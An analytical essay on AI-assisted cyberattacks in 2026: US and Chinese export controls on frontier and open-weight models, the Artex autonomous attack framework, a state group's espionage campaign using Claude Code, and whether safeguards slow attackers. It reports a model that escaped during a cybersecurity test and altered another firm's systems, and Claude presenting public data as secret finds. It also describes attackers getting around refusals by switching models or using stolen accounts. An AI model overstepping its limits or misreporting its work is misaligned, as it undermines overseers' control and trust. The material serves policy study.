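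A senior official blamed the dispute on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that it had given the exploit task from Amazon's report to eight other models, and that all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable. They included its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which belongs to an open-weight family. Anthropic also said that CAISI, which is part of the same Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

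If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable for something they could already do with a Chinese model. Officials may have feared that the technique would lead to something worse, and they couldn't have ruled that out in three days.

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Ten days before the restriction, the president had signed an order stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but Anthropic still needed approval under a different law.

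### A review for closed models

After June, developers had good reason to cooperate with the voluntary review promised in the executive order. The White House showed companies the framework for the review on 4 August but decided not to publish it. According to Axios' sources, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and neither term is clearly defined. The sources also said that it contains an explicit statement that it does not restrict open models after their release.

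The exclusion came from the framework, since the executive order refers to "AI models" in general and contains no exception for published weights. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the August meeting told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, so the exclusion may not last.

Defenders of the exclusion usually argue that a voluntary American review could never have reached the developers who matter most. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the review "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Companies take part to stay on good terms with the US government, and Moonshot, Kimi's developer, has little to gain from that.

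But American companies also publish weights. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a tester's configuration error during a cybersecurity evaluation and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to exempt the newer model from the tests its predecessor had to pass just because Meta chose to publish its weights.

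He also answers the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He argues that users can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). The comparison is weak, since fine-tuning a closed model usually takes place on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect the examples and stop the job. His conclusion still holds, because testers can remove an open model's refusals themselves and measure what it can do without them. They have to do this before release for the result to make any difference. A month's delay for testing is more worthwhile for an open model than for a closed one that the developer can switch off, because nobody can recall an open model after release.

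Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, Lawfare reports. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not affect China's progress and would probably steer the world's universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. This is a strong argument against banning only American open weights, but a weaker one against a 30-day test, which most developers could fit into their schedules.

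### Washington and the Chinese models

US officials have discussed several measures aimed directly at Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 the administration considered allowing American companies to host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach, according to Axios. The Commerce Department weighed using the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory against using the models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table".

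The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, under its older name, Zhipu, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A listing can make it harder for a developer to buy American technology, and so perhaps slow its next model, but it doesn't stop the developer from publishing a model's weights.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees criticized US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as adopters. The chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

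These proposals might protect American companies from a model with hidden flaws or from dependence on a rival state. They would hardly affect criminals who use the same model to attack those companies, because ransomware groups don't seek federal contracts. A strong American open model could also give attackers another option, unless its developer left out or reduced its hacking ability before publishing it.

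### China's proposal of October 2026

The Chinese government has authority over Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba that the US government lacks. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights whenever it wants, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought China users, prestige and a way to compete with expensive American services. Xi Jinping endorsed openness again in a July 2026 speech, in which he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

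On 16 October the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power (商务部, 2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, anyone exporting a listed technology has to register first, even if the export has already begun. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control.

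Two entries in China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies concern hacking directly. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) lists AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code as prohibited, and AI-assisted vulnerability discovery as restricted, which means that exporting it requires a licence. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and could endanger national security and the common security of humanity if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained them.

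The proposal also covers powerful models in general. According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗, a large model's core technology is restricted if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's ten best. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3 is skilled at writing exploits but has only 700 billion parameters, which shows that size is a poor measure of hacking skill. The general rule would cover it only if it met the training or ranking threshold.

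Some of the limits for agents come closer to hacking. One applies to planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with a success rate of at least 90% on each part. Taking over AISI's simulated company networks requires 23 or 32 steps, so a long attack needs this kind of planning. Customers also want it in agents that book travel or repair software.

The ministries exempt any technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. For future releases, the spokesperson promised automatic licences, which officials grant more or less on filing. The same treatment applies to models above 2 trillion parameters, according to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

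The proposal therefore never covered GLM-5.3, which anyone may still download. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview.

Whether later models can be released openly depends largely on how officials classify a general model that can also write malware. If they treat it as an ordinary large model, its developer can file a form and publish it. If they treat it as technology for generating malicious code, export is prohibited, and an automatic licence would presumably not help. The spokesperson didn't say which reading applies. Officials could therefore leave open releases alone for now and still have a legal ground for stopping one later, using the register to see which models are about to be exported.

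### What law can reach after publication

Once a model's weights are public, a government can still act against the platforms that distribute them, the computers that run them and the people who misuse them. MacCarthy puts much of his hope in the first two. He writes that attackers have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these. He compares the critics' argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and says that many countries banned guns and became safer.

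Guns are expensive to make and hard to smuggle in quantity, but one person who has a model can copy it for everyone else. GLM-5.3 takes up about 700 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about an hour and a half. Banning the model from Hugging Face would keep it from determined attackers only if the ban came before the first few downloads. After that, they could get it from a Chinese platform or from each other.

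States would do better to regulate computing power than model weights, because chips can't be copied. Most criminals would rent chips or pay a host by the token. Requiring hosts to identify their customers, keep records and filter requests would restore some of the safeguards that open-weight models lose when they are published. Hosts in the United States and allied countries would probably comply. Criminals could still look for a host elsewhere, though it would be somewhat slower, less reliable and more expensive. The rule would therefore mainly stop people with little skill or patience, and it would not affect intelligence services that have their own data centres.

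Breaking into computers is already a crime, with or without AI, so governments can punish misuse. The June executive order directed the attorney general to prioritize such cases. That may deter people the police can find, such as the hacker who edited his CV on his attack server, but it does little about hackers whom a foreign government employs or protects.

Courts could also hold developers liable for the harm their models do. Under an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, a claimant must show that the provider of AI software was at fault, not just that the software caused harm (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Publishing a capable hacking agent after ignoring a clear warning might conceivably count as fault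 one day. A victim abroad would still have to prove which model the attacker had used and bring the case in China.

Law can therefore achieve the most when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model, and only the developer's own government has firm control over that decision. MacCarthy suggests that the United States could gain some influence by requiring safety tests for all models that enter its market, including foreign and open ones. Chinese developers that want American customers might then accept testing, but those that publish for free and earn their money at home might not.

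### Export rules and restraint

An export rule limits who receives a capability without requiring anyone at home to give it up. The American order of June and the Chinese proposal of October both fit this description, but they define an export in nearly opposite ways.

| What happens | US order of June 2026 | Chinese proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses the model on the developer's servers | Needs a licence | Not an export of the model |
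| The developer installs unpublished weights abroad | Needs a licence | Needs a licence if the model is restricted |
| The developer publishes the weights | Did not arise, as both models were closed | Automatic licence; earlier releases exempt |
| Citizens use the model at home | Allowed, though Anthropic had to cut them off too | Not affected |

The US government treated a conversation with Claude as an export, so its order restricted a closed model that had filters, monitoring and account bans. China would let foreigners keep using even restricted models through Chinese companies' servers, where the companies can monitor them. Treating hosted use more leniently than installation abroad is sensible if the aim is to prevent misuse, but China's lenient treatment of open-source releases undoes most of the benefit. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign bank's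 computers, but could expect approval on filing if it released the same model as open source.

American policy has had a similar gap for longer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Such exemptions have a practical basis, since controls on open research would burden thousands of harmless projects. But they also give developers that find the rules burdensome another reason to publish their models.

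Other parts of the Chinese proposal look more like protection of national assets. 南风窗 reports that the proposal would ban the export of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, and of models trained on the state's most sensitive data. The magazine connects the new controls to the case of Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the deal. Such a ban would not commit China to refrain from using the agents itself, just as the United States did not commit to restraint by restoring access to Mythos 5 to American organisations first.

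Keeping a capability at home can still reduce crime, because fewer people outside the state can use it. Allies may see this differently, since in June foreign defenders lost access to Fable and Mythos along with foreign attackers. The attackers lost less, because many of them could use something else. An article in Lawfare rejects as a fallacy the broader idea that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to others.

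Both governments worry about non-state actors. China's spokesperson named them as a danger and proposed talks on the spread and loss of control of AI. MacCarthy thinks cooperation against cyberattacks is feasible as long as the shared interest stays clear, narrow and technical, and he notes that the two countries already work together against online scam centres. Safety talks between them were due to start in September 2026. An agreement not to publish models above a certain level of hacking skill would bind developers who don't follow Anthropic's example, and each government could enforce it on its own companies without giving up anything its own hackers use.

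Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop open releases, because the state already watches its domestic internet closely. He thinks it's entirely possible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests will lead Beijing to stop them.

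## Whether safeguards still slow attackers down

The common claim about refusals, filters and bans is that they discourage some attackers and slow the rest, because they increase the time, money and skill an attack requires and the risk of detection. Few people claim that they can stop every attacker. The first serious test of the common claim came in the autumn of 2026, when criminals and state hackers began using AI agents in large numbers.

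### Five kinds of friction

To attack a company with AI, someone has to get a model and its surrounding software running, pay for them, know enough to direct the work, put up with failed attempts, and avoid being noticed.

A closed service such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, comes ready to use. An attacker who wants to avoid its safeguards has to find a host or suitable hardware for another model, plus an agent program that passes the model's commands to hacking tools and returns the results. Much of this extra work comes from giving up a convenient product, so it disappears once someone publishes an equally convenient alternative.

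Cost is now a small obstacle, since a model can take over a test network for tens of dollars. Paying for access can also identify the customer, but attackers can avoid this by using stolen accounts. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found groups that stole keys to AI services and used those services to search for more keys, so the victims paid for the whole operation.

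Attackers' skill mattered more in the spring than by November. In May a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked the danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", as quoted in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. In November the FBI warned that people with minimal expertise could run complex attacks on several targets at once. Such attackers still have to choose victims and turn stolen data into money.

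Failed attempts delay a person much more than an agent, because an agent can retry faster. Suppose a model's safeguards block nine requests in ten. A person who spends half an hour on each try will need about five hours on average to get an answer, while an agent that tries every 20 seconds will need a little over three minutes. But automation doesn't reduce the risk that each attempt poses to the account. If each blocked request carries a 5% chance that the developer closes the account, nine blocked requests carry a 37% chance, however quickly the agent sends them.

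Both the AI company and the victim may notice an attack. Developer restraint adds only the risk that the company will notice. An attacker who runs a private copy of a model avoids that risk, but the victim may still notice the attack.

How much each kind of friction matters depends on the attacker. The table gives a rough judgement for late 2026.

| Friction | Low-skilled criminal | Organised group | State |
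|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Large, unless someone supplies a finished program | A few days' work | Negligible |
| Paying | Small sums, but a payment may identify the buyer | Small compared with its income | Negligible |
| Skill | Large for anything beyond well-known flaws | Can hire people who have it | Has it already |
| Failed attempts | Little lost time if an agent does the work | Delays cost income | Can wait, but a failure may alert an important target |
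| Being noticed by an AI company | Loss of the account, occasionally arrest | Loss of accounts and exposure of targets | Exposure of methods and targets; arrest is unlikely |

A free, easy-to-use attack program helps low-skilled criminals most, while a private copy of a strong model makes more difference to states and established gangs, which can already carry out the rest of an attack but need secrecy.

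### Artex and the attacks of autumn 2026

Artex is a free program of this kind. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and described it as a tool for authorised security tests. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents looks for weaknesses, breaks in and copies data with little further help. Artex has no model of its own but can connect to closed models such as Claude and GPT or to open-weight ones such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

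Attackers were using Artex by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November. In some cases they went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Attackers also used Artex against ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other firms' computers. Microsoft attributed that attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. It is unclear how far they got. One version of the FBI's alert describes access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but the version reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

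The NCSC published its own account, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on 24 November. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available attack programs, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Artex was the most prominent program, and the agency named five others.

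The NCSC found that the AI agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people do, but the weaknesses exploited were familiar and the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). The NCSC thought that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

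The best-known victim was the European Commission, which on 22 October detected the first signs of an attack. The attack reportedly disrupted its personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, spoke of an "AI-generated cyber campaign" without naming the tool. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, had identified it as Artex.

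The Commission caused some of the disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data, and Regnier knew of no ransom demand. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) describes the attacker as "an unknown individual or group". Until investigators identify the attacker and the model connected to Artex, outsiders can't tell whether any company's safeguards hindered the attack. The Commission had also disclosed two security incidents earlier in the year, before Artex existed.

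Other reports point to the same rise. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal who used a team of agents to steal thousands of login details in an afternoon. McCarthy and Ramati's *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (23 November 2026) reports "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents over the previous three weeks. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks, but the FBI and the NCSC have no such commercial interest and describe a similar trend.

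Nobody has a reliable count, and investigators will count careless Artex users more often than careful groups with private software, because Artex is unusually easy to recognise. It often leaves its own name in network traffic and file names, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.)

### What the attackers chose to run

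The FBI's November alert draws on an analysis of Artex installations that attackers controlled. Most ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which the FBI attributes to the models being reasonably capable, cheap and without visible guardrails for penetration testing. Since Artex also works with Claude and GPT, this is some evidence that safeguards lead attackers to choose other models.

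Price alone might explain the choice, though. DeepSeek's models cost a small fraction of what Claude does. A criminal who scans hundreds of companies for old security mistakes would probably pick the cheaper model even if Claude never refused a request.

Either way, the victims gained little from other AI companies' restraint, because attackers like these need only another competent model. Safeguards may have made some of them switch, but switching didn't make them noticeably less dangerous to a company with an unpatched server.

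The main change over the summer was that attacks became easier to set up. Capable open-weight models already existed, but Artex saved attackers the trouble of building an agent around them. No AI company's safeguards cover the agent, because Artex is an ordinary program that someone else wrote.

Artex's developer, Autumn-27, removed it from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but this came too late to limit the tool's spread. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition kept circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of Artex control panels that users had left visible on the public internet between June and late November. Of 8,427 panels, 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, and the publicity probably attracted users of every kind.

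### Saxe's warning about GLM-5.2

Soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June, the security researcher Joshua Saxe predicted much of this in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He conceded that attackers could already open fake accounts and talk closed models into helping, but he thought the AI company's records held them back. If the company discovered the abuse, even months later, it would have the attacker's methods, goals and targets in writing. Saxe compared this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch any cell at any time.

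Saxe argued that GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open-weight model widely considered able to carry out long jobs by itself. He said anyone could retrain it to comply with any request and run it on eight high-end chips "in a warehouse somewhere". He expected an underground trade in attack programs and private hosting to follow. He concluded that society should worry less about keeping the best models from attackers and more about getting them to defenders, even if some attackers got them too.

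He was right about the attack programs and roughly right about the timing, but the attackers' choice of model fits his explanation less well. If fear of records had been the main obstacle, they should have moved to private copies of GLM-5.2 or a similar model. Most of the Artex users whom investigators could observe chose a cheaper model instead. Artex connects to outside providers, so many of these users presumably sent their requests through a company that could have kept a record. By early November, more than 1,600 Artex control panels were open to the public internet, and any attackers among their owners can't have cared much about secrecy.

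These attackers may have thought records held by a Chinese company or a small host were harmless because nobody would read them or give them to the police. If so, records deter attackers only when someone examines them and acts on what they find. That still supports Saxe's point about Anthropic and OpenAI, which do both.

A simpler reply to Saxe is that many criminals use whatever is easiest. One reader of his article commented that DeepSeek's V4 models had already seemed very powerful, and was surprised that criminals hadn't adopted them. The reader guessed that large models were too hard to deploy and outside hosts too risky. By the autumn, a free program had made DeepSeek easy to use and it had become criminals' favourite, even though outside hosts were no more private than before.

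Saxe's argument is more convincing for attackers with valuable secrets, such as spies who spend months preparing to break into a defence ministry. The autumn's figures are also least informative about these attackers, because they rarely leave a control panel open.

### Why spies used Claude

The Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used a monitored model and left a detailed record. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September and published its findings in November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps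 four to six important decisions in each campaign.

Anthropic could not know why the group accepted the risk, but one likely reason is that open-weight models were still well behind closed ones at hacking. Claude Code also saved the group most of the work of building an agent, much as Artex did for criminals a year later. People still had to check what Claude found, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

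The penalty was also mild. The hackers lost accounts and some secrecy, but probably ran little risk of arrest as long as they stayed in China. They may have expected to get useful results before anyone noticed, and in a few cases they did.

Detection still allowed Anthropic, over about ten days, to ban the accounts, warn affected organisations and share information with the authorities. It could do this because it saw requests concerning all the targets, while each victim could see only its own network. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, each of the 30 organisations would have had to notice the attack by itself.

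But monitoring didn't prevent the first break-ins, and it ended the campaign only on Claude. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic's report lacked the technical details, such as internet addresses, that other companies would need to look for the same hackers.

Groups with similar backing have since used Artex. McCarthy and Ramati describe attempts by Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, to use it against software suppliers. Such groups may be moving away from monitored models, but their use of Artex doesn't show this, because Artex users can connect Claude as easily as DeepSeek.

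### What company reports leave out

Much of what outsiders know about criminals' use of AI comes from the companies that sell it. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that misused its models since February 2024. These hackers, scammers and propagandists mostly used AI to do familiar things faster, and OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given them new offensive abilities.

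Google's reports show attackers relying more and more on AI. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers were becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. The May edition described a move towards industrial-scale use, and the November edition was about teams of autonomous agents.

In November 2025, Google described PROMPTSTEAL, malware that Ukraine's emergency response team had found in July and that relied on an open-weight model on Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE (2025) identifies the Russia-linked group behind it as APT28. The same Google report also covers PROMPTFLUX, which called Gemini to rewrite its own code. Google could disable the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX, and Hugging Face could have done the same for PROMPTSTEAL, because neither program carried its own model. To avoid this, a group would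 have had to run the open-weight model on its own server. APT28 had the means to do so but used a public platform, presumably because that was easier.

These reports can't measure how well safeguards work, because an AI company sees only the attackers who come to it. Suppose 1,000 criminals want to use a model. Without safeguards, all of them use it and the company catches one in ten, so it reports 100 cases. With good safeguards and monitoring, 700 stay away and the company catches three in ten of the other 300, so it reports 90. The number of reported cases barely changes, although the number of criminals using the model has fallen by 70%.

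The company also wouldn't know what happened to the 700. The safeguards prevented a great deal of crime if they gave up, but mainly protected the company's reputation if they all switched to DeepSeek. A fall in reported cases is just as ambiguous, because it could result from less abuse or worse detection.

Evidence from victims and from attackers' own machines helps because it includes people who never used a closed model. Examples include the FBI's analysis of Artex installations and the leaked logs of an Artex user, which McCarthy and Ramati compared with the victim's records. But this evidence over-represents careless attackers and leaves out people who never attacked anyone because the first model they tried refused.

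### Do blocked offenders go elsewhere?

Criminologists have studied the same problem, which they call displacement, for decades. If the police guard one street, burglars may move to the next one or commit fewer burglaries. In the early 1980s West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 a year to about 50,000 by 1986, while car thefts rose by only a few thousand. Many of the thieves were evidently opportunists who didn't carry a helmet, and few switched to stealing cars.

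In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit. The evaluators looked for displacement, such as crime moving to neighbouring areas or offenders switching to similar crimes, in 574 comparisons and found it in 26% of them. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime that the measure hadn't targeted. Thirteen studies had enough data to measure how much crime moved to other places, and when some did, it was usually less than the amount prevented.

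The 26% is a share of comparisons, so it doesn't show what share of offenders went elsewhere. Evaluators could also miss offenders who moved beyond the areas they checked. That limitation matters for AI because physical distance doesn't make one model harder to reach online than another.

A better comparison is with booters, websites that knock a chosen victim offline for a few dollars. Like a lenient AI service, a booter sells an attack to people who couldn't carry it out themselves. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Ben Collier, Daniel Thomas and colleagues, examined five years of attacks and found that closing a single site reduced them only briefly. When the forum HackForums closed its whole market for booters, attacks fell for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI made arrests and seized many sites, which reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

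In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Daniel Kopp and colleagues studied the same FBI operation using different traffic data and found no significant reduction in the attack traffic that reached victims. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Anh Vu and colleagues studied two later waves of seizures. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most, and the second had hardly any effect. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, after a median of one day.

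These studies make it likely that some people will give up when a model refuses to help, particularly bored or curious people with little need to attack anyone. They also suggest that restraint by many developers at once would achieve much more than restraint by one. Customers who lose one booter move to another, but the effect of closing a whole market lasted months.

The comparison is too optimistic in other ways. A ransomware gang will put more effort into finding another tool than booter customers, who are often teenagers trying to win an online game. Switching is also easier for an Artex user, who can connect a different model, than for a burglar, who has to learn a new street.

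Vu found that the booters that came back after the seizures had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, even though the new sites closely resembled the old ones. Police had also set up fake booters, and customers became less sure that the services were safe to use. Similarly, someone who buys stolen access to Claude, or rents an unrestricted model from a stranger, can't be sure who else reads the requests. Police and AI companies could increase that doubt cheaply, but it wouldn't affect anyone who runs a downloaded model at home.

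## What restricted access gives defenders and what it costs them

Slowing attackers down helps more if defenders use the time. A company that withholds its strongest model from the public can still give selected defenders access, so that they can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers can download a model that finds the same ones. This head start is roughly as long as the capability gap, which AISI's July estimate put at 4 to 7 months. The drawback is that the filters block defenders without special access as well as criminals.

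### Who got Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names as partners the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

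Anthropic favoured such partners because fixing their software protects everyone who uses it. A hospital that has never heard of Mythos is safer after Microsoft fixes Windows, provided the hospital installs the update.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

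The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complained that Anthropic withholds the details. If he is right, defenders never had much of a head start, because attackers could have found the same flaws with models already on sale. Mozilla's figures are evidence against him, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

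The public can't see most of what the partners repaired. Microsoft fixed 118 vulnerabilities in its May monthly update (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday May 2026*) and 570 in its July update (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*). Microsoft had said its updates would keep growing for some time. Mythos may account for part of the increase, but Microsoft and outside researchers were also using other AI tools.

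### Thousands found, hundreds fixed

Outsiders can follow the work on open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those, confirming 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical.

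By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and they had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some of them fix flaws without announcing it, and many were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

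| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic disclosed about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic disclosed no more flaws.

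The security company VulnCheck counted even fewer fixes. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by its researcher Garrity (2026), reported 202 fixes among 26,153 findings. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. Both counts use entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. The dashboard's total is presumably higher because it includes every patch Anthropic knows of. Dividing 217 by 37,966 also makes maintainers look slower than they are, because Anthropic had never sent them most of the findings.

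Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and accepted only part of it. He points out that the public record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Those companies pay engineers to fix flaws, so they have probably repaired a much larger share of theirs than the volunteers have.

Anthropic's experience with a weaker model supports this. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes repairs. Customers used it with Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code instead of waiting for a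 volunteer to handle a stranger's report.

### Repairs against the clock

Finding a flaw during the head start helps defenders only if users have the fix before attackers find the flaw too. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw. By convention, the finder then waits about 45 more days before publishing details, so that users can update. The two steps together take about two months, well under the gap.

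But the average covers only patched flaws, and in May one in seven had been patched. It also leaves out the time before a maintainer learns of the flaw. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that six months of scanning had produced over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Reviewing the rest at the same speed would take almost two years.

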